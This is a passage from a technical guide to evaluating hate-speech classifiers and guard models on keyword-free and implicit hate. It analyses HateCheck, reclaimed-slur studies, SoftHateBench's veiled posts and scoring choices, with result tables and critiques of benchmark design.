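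A slur filter would miss most of HateCheck's hateful cases, because only one of the 18 hateful tests, with 144 cases, is about slurs. But most of the other tests express hostility with words such as "hate", "disgusting" and "scum", or with open threats. Only the test of implicit derogation, with 140 cases, comes close to hate without keywords, and one of its examples is "I'd rather die than date [GROUP]". High recall on HateCheck is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can find hate that a reader has to infer, and the non-hateful contrast items are more demanding than the hateful ones.

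### Perspective's results on HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues ran Google's Perspective on HateCheck in December 2020, so the results are dated. Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones. A test with only hateful cases would have produced just the first figure. Overall accuracy was 76.6%, not far above the 68.8% that a classifier would get by labelling everything hateful.

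The table shows accuracy on each of the 11 contrast tests, with BERT trained on the Davidson dataset for comparison.

| Contrast test | Cases | Perspective | BERT (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word that can be a slur, used in another sense | 30 | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | 28.4% | 39.5% |
| Harmless profanity | 100 | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Negated hate ("No [GROUP] deserves to die") | 133 | 3.8% | 12.8% |
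| Neutral statement about a group | 126 | 84.1% | 20.6% |
| Positive statement about a group | 189 | 54.0% | 21.7% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 18.4% | 29.1% |
| Abuse of an object | 65 | 95.4% | 87.7% |
| Abuse of an individual, not as a group member | 65 | 84.6% | 27.7% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group, such as a profession | 62 | 62.9% | 35.5% |

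Perspective usually classified hostile words aimed at objects and neutral sentences about groups correctly. It failed when a sentence both mentioned a group and contained a hostile phrase, even if the other words reversed the meaning. It got five of the 133 negated cases right. This suggests it was reacting to the combination and largely ignoring words like "no" and "stop". Its near-perfect score on profanity shows that it could handle some misleading words. However, *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026) found that harmless swearing still misled several newer open models.

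Perspective flagged 66% of the hateful slur cases, which would suggest mediocre but real detection if there were no contrast items. But it also flagged 72% of the reclaimed slur cases, including all 51 that used three of the five reclaimed terms. Its 23 correct answers on reclaimed slurs all came from the other two terms, so the result depended mostly on which word appeared.

Among HateCheck's hateful items, Perspective detected 98.6% of explicit dehumanisation and 85.0% of implicit derogation. The gap is modest, probably because the implicit cases are still fairly blunt.

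A test made up only of contrast items would be just as misleading as a hate-only test. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool that the team tested in January 2021, scored 86.6% on the non-hateful cases, far better than Perspective, and got every neutral and positive statement about a group right. But it did well on these cases because it flagged very little, and it caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases.

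Overall accuracy on non-hateful items also depends on how many of each type the builder includes. Without the negated hate and counter-speech, Perspective's accuracy would have been about 70% instead of 48%. A false-positive rate therefore needs a breakdown by item type.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, not that it is strong in general.

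Some non-hateful items are still unacceptable. HateCheck's contrast items include "I will hurt you", which doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a group but breaks most platforms' rules. Kim found that quite a few contrast items were offensive or borderline. When Kim and two supervisors relabelled 254 cases from HateCheck and an extension of it as hateful, offensive or clean, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.62. Guard models' policies often cover threats and harassment as well as hate, so the builder should remove unacceptable items before testing a guard model, or count only flags in its hate category.

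### Reclaimed slurs in real posts

HateCheck's reclaimed slurs appear in invented sentences with one agreed label. Real posts are much harder to label, even for members of the group concerned. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs, one anti-Black, one homophobic and one sexist. They collected about 12,000 tweets, added texts from existing datasets and selected 100 texts for each slur. They chose texts that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic.

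Each of the 21 annotators belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they were labelling. For each text, they were asked to assume that the author was also a member, then decide whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Fleiss' kappa but allows for missing answers. With pride and camaraderie combined into one "reclaimed" label, alpha was 0.21 for the sexist slur, 0.10 for the homophobic one and −0.03 for the anti-Black one, which is no better than chance.

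Chance and colleagues argue that this disagreement comes from people's different experiences of a slur, not from careless labelling. The texts also lacked context. One annotator thought a tweet alluded to Beyoncé, while another found it meaningless, and they gave it opposite labels.

The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each text, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't. The researchers compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for identity attacks. For the anti-Black slur, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators supposed the author was a member and 0.14 when they supposed otherwise. Perspective's scores were thus much closer to what annotators wanted for outsiders, although it had no information about who wrote the texts.

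The correct label for many reclaimed-slur items depends on who is speaking. Such an item belongs in the test only if the classifier is also given that information, or if the text makes it clear, as when someone uses the slur about themselves. Otherwise the test rewards classifiers that match the builder's assumption about the speaker.

### Eight language-model systems and 300 slurs

Chance and Chang later based an audit on these 300 texts. They tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline. Although the study is recent, it tested older models, so it doesn't show how current ones perform.

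The researchers used a majority vote to label each text reclaimed or derogatory, then measured each system's agreement with that label using Cohen's kappa. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the anti-Black slur, nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the texts were reclaimed, so a system that never flagged anything would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt defined both uses.

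These scores are very poor, partly because of the labels. The systems did worst on the anti-Black slur, which was also the one annotators agreed on least. If six people agree no more often than chance, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and no classifier could match it reliably. There is no human baseline, which would score each annotator's answers against the majority vote of the others. A kappa of 0.2 would be a poor result for a model if people reached 0.7, but not if they also reached 0.2.

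Two features of the data add to the doubt. Nearly half the texts (141 of 300) came from DynaHate, whose annotators wrote or altered texts to fool a classifier, so these texts may not reflect how communities use the slurs. Chance and Chang also counted the answer "neither" as derogatory. Some texts use the homophobic slur in its British sense of a cigarette, or the sexist one for a female dog, and an annotator who sensibly chose "neither" for these would have helped to label them derogatory.

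### When "harmful request" stands in for "derogatory"

Chance and Chang also gave the systems different tasks. They asked the general-purpose models directly whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory, but for LlamaGuard 3 they counted every "unsafe" verdict as "derogatory".

WildGuard fit the task least well, because the texts weren't requests and Chance and Chang had to count its "harmful request" output as "derogatory". It flagged every reclaimed text and almost every derogatory one, so its accuracy was 37% and its F1 for reclaimed slurs was 0.

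Disagreement among annotators can't explain this result, and a platform that used WildGuard this way would block every post in the test that used a reclaimed slur. But the result is weak evidence about whether the model can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones, because it wasn't asked to. It also doesn't show that the slurs caused the flags. Every text contained a slur, so the test can't rule out that WildGuard flags ordinary social media posts too. Running it on harmless posts without slurs would have shown whether it does.

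### When a score rises because the classifier flags less

ShieldGemma's result shows that a classifier's score can improve even as its recall falls. Chance and Chang counted a text as derogatory if ShieldGemma gave it a violation probability above 0.5. When they added to the policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system.

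That F1 treats reclaimed texts as the class to find, so it can rise when a system simply flags less. The added statement lowered the average violation probability by 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so more texts of both kinds fell below the cut-off. Because most texts in the set were reclaimed and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, F1 rose even though the risk of missing real abuse also rose.

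A system that flagged nothing would have scored even better on this measure, with an F1 of about 0.74, because it would have found every reclaimed text with a precision of 59%.

Chance and Chang conclude that the new policy didn't help ShieldGemma tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. That may be slightly too harsh, since scores for reclaimed texts fell about twice as far as scores for derogatory texts, but two averages aren't enough to tell. A clearer test would measure the share of each kind of text flagged before and after the change, and compare the new policy with simply raising the cut-off under the old one. If both give the same trade-off between clearing reclaimed texts and catching derogatory ones, the extra wording has no benefit over a higher cut-off.

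### Slurs in positive sentences

Templates let researchers change one part of a sentence and keep the rest fixed. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania study, uses them to build about 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Each of the 958,500 hateful sentences combines "all" or "some", a group and a hostile phrase, and most add a call to exclude or harm the group. The other sentences in the set are positive or neutral. Some of the group names are slurs.

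Seven systems scored the sentences: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. These are older models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores from different systems aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40, while Mistral's cut-off was about 0.63.

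The systems differed most strikingly on sentences such as "All [SLUR] are great people." When the slur was anti-Black, Claude gave these sentences scores from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave them scores from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude evidently gave more weight to the slur than to the praise, and OpenAI's service did the opposite.

It isn't clear which system was right. Fasching and Lelkes introduce these sentences as a test of slurs in non-hateful contexts but analyse them as implicit hate speech. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from the researchers' school, the Annenberg School for Communication, also presents them as non-hateful. Claude made the errors under one description and OpenAI's service under the other. The researchers deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, and they were still working on a comparison with human judgements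 when the summary was written.

The same problem affects some positive sentences without slurs. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise for white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members, which Fasching and Lelkes count as false positives. But Latent Hatred classifies praise for hate groups as incitement. A template can guarantee that a sentence is grammatical and contains a positive word, but people still have to confirm that it isn't hateful. Without that check, Fasching and Lelkes's study is good evidence that the systems disagree, but poor evidence about which ones over-flag.

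### Harmless text about a group, without a slur

Harmless text without slurs is worth testing because it is the closest match for keyword-free hate. When neither class contains slurs, a classifier can't use them to tell the two apart, but it may treat the group's name as a sign of hate instead. BERT trained on the Davidson dataset flagged about four fifths of HateCheck's neutral statements about groups, such as "I live with two [GROUP]."

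Newer systems handle simple sentences of this kind much better. Most systems had an average hate score below 0.02 on the Pennsylvania study's positive sentences without slurs. But those sentences contain nothing alarming, except perhaps the group's name. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) covers harder material, in which a harmless text names a group and also mentions a sensitive topic such as crime. One example is a news headline about vandals who targeted the home of Black women.

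One study tested LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all now outdated, on Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen, using five styles of prompt. It detected over-flagging by comparing recall with precision. Recall is higher exactly when a model flags more items as hateful than the dataset actually contains.

On Latent Hatred, Mixtral's recall was 20 to 50 points higher than its precision, depending on the prompt. LLaMA-2 also flagged too many non-hateful items on Latent Hatred and SBIC with most prompts, though it was fairly balanced when the prompt asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly under-flagged, missing some implicit hate. Much of this is not visible in F1 scores, since a model's best F1 sometimes came with a large gap between precision and recall.

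The same models showed no general tendency to over-flag on ToxiGen, so testing on it alone would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to ToxiGen's benign statements, which may name a group or touch on something sensitive but don't do both. One describes Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century, and another expresses relief at confiding in someone.

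The explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading examples. The datasets also differ in how clear their hateful items are and how reliable their labels are, and some of the "harmless" tweets in Latent Hatred may be mislabelled. A controlled test would take one set of harmless sentences and vary only the group and the topic:

| | Ordinary topic | Sensitive topic |
|---|---|---|
| **No group named** | "The bakery on our street opens at seven." | "Burglars broke into the bakery on our street." |
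| **Group named** | "The [GROUP] bakery on our street opens at seven." | "Burglars broke into the [GROUP] bakery on our street." |

If a classifier flags only the last sentence, the combination is the cause. If it flags both sentences in the bottom row, the group's name is enough to trigger a flag.

In a contextual test set, the largest share of the non-hateful items should be sentences that mention a group together with a sensitive topic. Hate speech without keywords is often about crime, immigration or religion, but so are news reports, complaints about discrimination and ordinary political arguments. The builder should choose non-hateful items on these topics for every group in the set, in roughly the same proportions as the hateful items. Annotators should label the hateful and non-hateful items together, without knowing which label the builder intended.

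## Running the classifiers and measuring the drop on keyword-free hate

The same model can score quite differently on the same posts depending on how the tester words the prompt, converts outputs into labels and counts refusals. Testers should settle these choices in advance and apply them to every slice. Otherwise, a drop on keyword-free items may come partly from these choices.

### What to fix and report

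| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, means of access, date of the run and any reasoning setting |
| Prompt | Full text, including the definition of hate speech and the required form of answer |
| Decision rule | Which outputs count as "hateful", and any threshold |
| Refusals and unusable answers | How many occurred in each slice, and how the score treats them |
| Repeated runs | How many, what changed between them and how much the scores varied |
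| Input format | Whether the classifier received the post alone or as a message in a chat |

The test date matters because providers update hosted models. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation service in April 2025 under the name "omni-moderation-latest". That name can later refer to a newer version, so someone who repeats the test may get a different model.

The same study scored each moderation system under a broad rule, which counted any flag as a detection, and a narrow rule, which counted only flags for hate speech. The broad rule can credit a guard model with a detection even when it flagged the text for the wrong reason. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models and found that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.60), while Llama Guard agreed much less with either (0.34 and 0.30). Llama Guard's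 categories follow Meta's usage policy, and in one subset of the data, 69% of its verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy.

A comparison can also score two guard models by different rules. *HatePrototypes* (2025) counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as hateful, but for BLOOMz-Guard it counted only hate-related categories with a probability above 0.5. Even a shared threshold of 0.5 wouldn't make their results comparable. It is fairer to set each threshold on separate data so that every system has the same false-positive rate, say 5%, and then compare recall.

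Guard models built for chat usually expect a user's message or a chatbot's reply, not a social media post. WildGuard's results on reclaimed slurs showed how misleading this mismatch can be. The tester should use the developer's prompt format, try a small sample of posts as both user messages and chatbot replies, and check that the model can at least detect explicit hate in bare posts.

The way refusals are counted can change recall by many points. A model that flags 70 of 100 hateful posts, clears 10 and refuses to answer on 20 has a recall of 70% if refusals count as misses, 90% if they count as flags and 87.5% if the tester drops them. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), a study of hateful memes, assumed that hate speech triggers the model's safety filter. But a filter that reacts to slurs would also react to a harmless post that quotes one. If slurs cause more refusals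 than politely worded hate does, counting refusals as flags will also exaggerate the drop on keyword-free items.

Unusable answers need the same care, because answer format can affect scores in ways that have little to do with recognizing hate. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained models of several sizes to answer questions about hate speech. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, often scored worse than chance because it frequently failed to answer "yes" or "no" when asked to. Asking for a letter instead of a category's full name also raised scores substantially.

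Finally, a single run can mislead, especially about recall. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* trained each classifier five times with different random seeds. The recall of one classifier, Stella, on Latent Hatred had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 0.7 for its macro-F1. Runs that caught more hate presumably also flagged more harmless tweets, which kept macro-F1 steady. For a prompted LLM classifier, repeating the same prompt at a temperature of zero reveals little about stability, because the model chooses the most likely next word each time. Rewording the prompt is a better test.

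### One standpoint in four versions

Su and colleagues' SoftHateBench is well suited to measuring the drop because each hateful standpoint appears in four versions. The originals are 4,745 posts from six older datasets, including Davidson, HateXplain and Latent Hatred. Most are openly hostile, though some are ironic or coded.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, identified each post's standpoint and target, then wrote three softer versions of the post. The "argument" version supports the standpoint with reasonable-sounding statements about the group. The "coded" version replaces the group's name with an indirect reference. The "veiled" version is a social media post that makes the same case by insinuation, without naming the group.

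Su and colleagues ran twelve systems on all four versions. The table below gives each system's recall, and the last column shows which systems had also helped select the originals.

| System | Original | Argument | Coded | Veiled | Helped select originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | 77.9% | 38.0% | 30.4% | 17.0% | Yes |
| HateBERT (GroNLP) | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | Yes |
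| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% | No |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% | No |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% | No |
| Llama3.2-3B | 94.8% | 64.6% | 40.8% | 30.4% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% | Yes |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% | Yes |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% | Yes |
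| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% | Yes |
| **Average** | **76.8%** | **43.5%** | **32.9%** | **21.2%** | |

All twelve systems did worse on the veiled posts than on the originals. GPT-5-mini had the highest recall on veiled posts but still missed half of them. LlamaGuard3-1B caught 71.2% of the originals but almost none of the veiled posts. Its score on the originals shows that it could handle bare posts, so the input format alone can't explain the drop.

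The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and nine of the twelve have about four billion parameters or fewer. They resemble the small models that a platform might run on every post, but their results are weak evidence about the strongest models available in late 2026.

The HateBERT row probably shouldn't be in the table. Edman and colleagues describe HateBERT as BERT with additional general language training on posts from banned Reddit communities. Such a model still has to learn to classify from labelled posts. Su and colleagues used the published encoder models without further fine-tuning, so if the GroNLP version of HateBERT was the general one, its outputs were close to meaningless. Leaving the row out raises the averages to 81.6%, 47.4%, 35.9% and 23.1%, which makes the drop slightly larger.

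Qwen3Guard's results are also odd, because its recall rose from 27.7% to 70.8% when only the group's name changed to an indirect reference. Su and colleagues conclude that the model is more sensitive to coded references to groups. It might instead tend to flag any post that refers vaguely to a group, including harmless posts. Telling these explanations apart requires harmless posts with the same coded references, but the main test contains only hateful posts.

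### What happens when non-hateful posts are added

In a smaller comparison, Su and colleagues added non-hateful posts. They took 500 of the hostile standpoints, had DeepSeek produce a friendly counterpart to each, such as the view that [GROUP] should be welcomed, and generated a reasoned argument for each counterpart in the same way. They then compared three models' accuracy on this set with their accuracy on two older benchmarks. The last row gives the accuracy of a classifier that always chooses the more common label.

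| System | HateCheck | Latent Hatred | SoftHateBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.6% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.8% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Always the commoner label | 68.8% | about 62% | 50% |

The Latent Hatred baseline assumes the version with 21,480 tweets, and the SoftHateBench baseline assumes equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts.

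All three models did best on HateCheck, whose short sentences mostly express hostility openly, and worst on SoftHateBench. But the baselines also fall from left to right, so the raw scores exaggerate the differences. GPT-5-mini avoided 84% of the baseline's errors on HateCheck, 50% on Latent Hatred and 45% on SoftHateBench. By that measure, SoftHateBench was only a little harder for it than Latent Hatred. The difference was much larger for GPT-OSS-20B, which avoided 38% of the errors on Latent Hatred and 10% on SoftHateBench.

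The published scores also imply false-positive rates, assuming that half the posts were hateful and that these were the veiled ones. GPT-5-mini got 49.8% of the veiled posts right, so it must have got 95.4% of the non-hateful posts right to average 72.6%, which is a false-positive rate of 4.6%. The same calculation gives about 0% for DeepSeek and 0.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. The assumptions also reproduce the published macro-F1 of all three models to within rounding, so they are very probably correct.

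Nearly all the errors were misses. DeepSeek missed three quarters of the veiled posts while flagging essentially none of the non-hateful ones, so it may be able to tell them apart but require too much evidence before flagging a post. Asking each model for a probability instead of a verdict would show how much recall it could gain by accepting a few more false positives.

However, the low false-positive rates are weaker evidence than they look, because an argument that a group deserves protection is much easier to recognize as non-hateful than a crime report that names the group.

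### How the selection of posts affects the drop

Su and colleagues began with 35,084 posts that earlier annotators had labelled hateful. They ran 11 detectors on these posts, kept the 16,426 that at least eight detectors flagged, and chose the final 4,745 from those. This filter was meant to remove mislabelled posts, but it also guaranteed high recall on the original posts. Because at least 8 of the 11 detectors flagged each post, their average recall must be at least 8/11, or 72.7%.

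Six of the 11 detectors were also among the twelve systems in the test. Here is how they compare with five systems that had no vote, leaving out the doubtful HateBERT row:

| | Original | Veiled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six systems that helped select the originals | 75.3% | 16.1% | 59.2 points |
| Five systems that didn't | 89.1% | 31.5% | 57.6 points |

The drop is almost the same for the six models that voted and the five that didn't, so reusing the detectors doesn't explain it. Model type confounds the comparison, though, because the voters are mostly encoders and guard models, while the other five are all general-purpose language models.

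The vote may still have helped the classifiers that took no part in it, because a post that eight detectors agree on is likely to be easy for other systems too. More than half of the candidate posts failed the vote. At most seven of the 11 detectors flagged each of these, so on average the detectors caught at most 63.6% of them. Some of these posts were no doubt mislabelled, but others must have been hateful posts that are hard to detect. The 76.8% is therefore recall on relatively easy posts, and the drop from ordinary to veiled hateful posts is probably smaller than the table suggests.

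The softer posts include only those that a safety filter made up of two encoder classifiers did not flag. Neither encoder was among the twelve systems, but Phang and colleagues found with other tasks that removing items that are easy for one model tends to lower other models' scores too. The effect may be strongest for similar models, which would especially disadvantage HateBERT and HateRoBERTa. So their very low scores on the softer posts are poor evidence that encoders are worse than language models at inference.

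The originals and the softened versions differ in style as well as in how openly they express hostility. People wrote the originals, often in a few angry words, while DeepSeek wrote the softened versions in longer, calmer sentences. A classifier might react to the style. The softened posts are at least realistic. When judges saw 155 of them mixed with 155 real posts from X, they told them apart correctly only 57.1% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

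Two more tests would show how much these choices matter. The first is to have DeepSeek rewrite the originals in the same calm style but keep the hostility explicit. If recall stayed near 77%, style wouldn't be the cause of the drop. The second is to run the twelve systems on the 155 real posts, which no safety filter had screened.

The vote affects the scores on the original posts, so it doesn't explain the low scores on the veiled ones. GPT-5-mini's 49.8% on veiled posts would be poor whatever it had scored on the originals, though how poor depends on whether the veiled posts are really hateful.

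### What recall could be if some labels are wrong

Three trained judges checked 500 standpoints in each of the softer versions, deciding for each post whether a reader could infer a hostile standpoint without relying on slurs or threats. By majority vote, they confirmed 85% of the argument posts, 76% of the coded ones and 64% of the veiled ones. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 even on the veiled posts.

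If 64% is the right figure for all the veiled posts, then 36 of every 100 shouldn't count as hateful. GPT-5-mini flagged 49.8 of every 100, but its published recall doesn't show how many of those were among the 64 valid ones. There are two extreme possibilities:

- **Highest possible recall.** Every flagged post is valid. The model then caught 49.8 of the 64 valid posts, which is 77.8%.
- **Lowest possible recall.** The model flagged all 36 invalid posts. That leaves 13.8 flags for the 64 valid posts, which is 21.6%.

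In general, if r is the published recall and v is the share of valid items, recall on the valid items lies between (r − (1 − v)) / v and r / v, with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. The same calculation for all three versions gives:

| Version | Confirmed by judges | GPT-5-mini's published recall | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 85% | 70.4% | 65.2% | 82.8% |
| Coded | 76% | 49.4% | 33.4% | 65.0% |
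| Veiled | 64% | 49.8% | 21.6% | 77.8% |

The range for veiled posts is too wide to say whether GPT-5-mini is fairly good or very bad at recognizing them. Sampling error in the judges' figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of 59.7% to 68.1%, widens the range further. At the lower end of that interval, recall could be from 15.9% to 83.4%.

Wrong labels on the veiled posts still can't explain the whole drop. In every row, the highest possible recall is below the 91.6% that GPT-5-mini achieved on the originals, assuming the originals' labels are correct. Even allowing for wrong labels, the twelve systems' average recall on valid veiled posts is at most 33.1%, and LlamaGuard3-1B's is at most 0.9%.

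The lowest bound for GPT-5-mini is also implausible, because it requires the model to flag every post that people considered not hateful (invalid) while missing most of those they considered hateful (valid). If the model flags valid posts at least as often as invalid ones, its recall on valid posts is at least 49.8%. If it flags invalid posts as rarely as it flags the friendly arguments (4.6%), that recall is about 75%. The actual recall is probably between these figures, since the model is more likely to flag an ambiguous post than a friendly one.

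The judges checked 500 veiled posts and confirmed about 320 of them. Scoring each system on only the confirmed posts would give a direct measurement instead of an estimate, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

As with ToxiGen, the invalid labels would also keep even a perfect classifier from scoring 100%. Its accuracy on the veiled posts and an equal number of harmless ones would be just 82%, and GPT-5-mini's 72.6% looks better when compared with that maximum.

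One reason for the invalid labels is that each softer post inherits its label from the original. One original post is about burning a woman's headscarf. The argument version states that public institutions often ban clothing they associate with a religious ideology, and that schools and governments in secular countries have rejected the headscarves worn by [GROUP] women. Both statements could appear in a news report. Someone who has read the original can tell what conclusion they are meant to support, but a classifier is given only the statements. The judges could identify the target group in only 68% of the veiled posts.

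Whether some of the remaining misses count as errors depends on which groups a policy protects. SoftHateBench includes attacks on social classes and political groups, and recall was lowest for these. GPT-5-mini caught 84.7% of the argument posts about gay men and lesbians but only 20% of those about "the elite", and DeepSeek caught none of the posts about the elite. Most definitions don't treat the elite as a protected group, so not flagging these posts may be correct. The figures for the elite also appear to rest on only about 30 posts. For attacks on men, a larger set, DeepSeek's recall fell from 62.0% on the originals to 8.5% on the argument versions, but some definitions, such as Dynamic's, exclude such attacks.

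### Adding the unstated premise

Su and colleagues also tried to find out why models miss these posts. A softened post leaves out a premise, an intermediate step between its statements and the hostile conclusion. The researchers added this premise to the input and ran three small models again. Recall rose for all three models on all three softer versions. Qwen3-4B's recall on veiled posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. Also adding the general rule that links the premise to the conclusion raised it to 94.2%.

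They conclude that the models can recognize hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. However, the added premise may be openly hostile. The paper's example, "[GROUP] harm our community," names the group, which the veiled post avoids doing, and states the accusation outright. A post with that sentence attached is no longer keyword-free in any useful sense. With the premise added, Qwen3-4B's recall is 92.4%, almost the same as its 93.5% on the originals, as one would expect if the premise had made the veiled posts explicit again.

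The experiment evidently rules out the explanation that Qwen3-4B treats hostility towards these groups as acceptable, because the model flags the hostility once someone states it. It is still unclear whether the model would reach the right answer by working out the premise itself.

Three controls would help:

- **Premise alone.** If the model flags the premise as often without the post, the post contributed nothing to the result.
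- **Premise with a harmless post.** If the model flags this combination too, it is reacting to the added sentence and not to the connection between the two.
- **The model's own premise.** The model first writes down what the post implies, then classifies the post. If recall rises without more false positives, missing inference really was the problem.

The third control comes closest to real moderation, where nobody supplies the premise. Reasoning before answering isn't enough. GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons step by step before giving its label, caught 10.7% of the veiled posts, while the much smaller Gemma3-4B caught 42.0%. But Gemma's false-positive rate isn't known, and it may flag more posts of every kind.

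### Results from other data and other models

SoftHateBench's posts are generated and were selected in an unusual way, but a study of Bangla suggests that recall also falls on implicit hate that people wrote. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained six classifiers on existing Bangla datasets and tested them on about 200 posts, nearly all collected by hand from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The best classifier, BanglaBERT, scored 88.2% on explicit hate and 63.4% on implicit hate. The other five had gaps of between 24 and 28 points.

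This 25-point gap is less than half the average drop from original to veiled posts in SoftHateBench. That is consistent with the suspicion that the benchmark's design enlarged the drop, although the languages, models and types of implicit hate also differ. The test set had only 60 implicit posts, so the margin of error is about 12 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

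The labels are a bigger worry. Tisha and colleagues' examples of implicit hate include a sarcastic remark that everyone is a leader nowadays and ironic praise of someone as a great patriot. Neither attacks a protected group, so a classifier that doesn't flag them may be right. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects a broad definition of implicit hate.

Translating emojis into words instead of deleting them raised BanglaBERT's F1 from 0.63 to 0.75. One emoji, for example, became the Bangla word for "disgusting". The classifier did better when preprocessing put the writer's attitude into words but, as with the added premise, this doesn't show that it could infer that attitude from an ordinary sentence.

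Tisha and colleagues did not test any large language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, frequently misread hate expressed through metaphors. This finding agrees with the SoftHateBench results, but GPT-4o is another model that is no longer current.

Classifiers trained on implicit hate do much better, even when they are fairly small. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* fine-tuned four embedding models on the implicit and harmless tweets in Latent Hatred. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On held-out tweets from the same dataset, the models caught 71% to 80% of the implicit hate and flagged 10% to 16% of the harmless tweets. BERTweet, an older kind of encoder, caught 82% but flagged 21% of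 the harmless tweets.

But much of this ability may be specific to the dataset. When E5, the smallest of the four, was trained on SBIC, its macro-F1 was 86.7 on SBIC's test posts but 58.7 on Latent Hatred. The largest, NV-Embed, transferred better. After training on Latent Hatred, it scored 81.2 there, 77.0 on SBIC and 72.6 on DynaHate. Its highest score was 84.8 on ToxiGen, whose generated statements may be easier to classify.

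Edman and colleagues tried to overcome this dependence by training one model on many datasets. They converted 36 English datasets into more than 600,000 questions and answers, fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-4B on them, and named the resulting model HIPPO. It averaged 70.3 over 17 tasks, most of them scored by macro-F1, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5-mini.

That comparison favours HIPPO, because it had trained on other examples from every dataset in the test. When the researchers left each dataset out of training before testing on it, the average fell to 56.4, about level with GPT-5-mini. The model had scored 50.4 before this training, so only 6 points of its 20-point gain carried over to unfamiliar datasets. The rest came from learning how each dataset's annotators had applied their labels.

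None of the 17 tasks measures implicit hate separately, so HIPPO's average can't confirm or contradict the drop in SoftHateBench. But HIPPO's training included writing out the implied meaning of about 6,400 tweets from Latent Hatred, which is close to the step that Qwen3-4B seemed unable to perform on veiled posts. Running HIPPO on SoftHateBench, with matched harmless posts, would test whether such training helps a model find hostility without having it spelled out.

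## Finding out why a classifier got an item wrong

Recall on keyword-free items shows how often a classifier misses them, but not why, and the fix depends on the cause. For example, a glossary can help a model that doesn't know a coded term, but not one that uses a narrower definition of hate. Most wrong answers have at least one of five causes, and each cause has an edit or question that helps isolate it.

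| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The classifier relies on particular words | Swap a slur for a neutral group name, and add a slur to a harmless sentence |
| It misses an inference | State the implied claim separately |
| It doesn't know a coded term | Supply a glossary entry |
| It has a different threshold for what counts as hate | Ask which definition it applied, then supply one that clearly covers the post |
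| The label is wrong | Send the item back to judges |

### One missed post and what each cause predicts

Suppose a test set contains the post "This was a safe street until the [CODED TERM] moved in." The masked term is an everyday word that members of a hostile forum use to mean [GROUP]. The test set labels the post hateful, but a prompted LLM classifier answers "not hateful".

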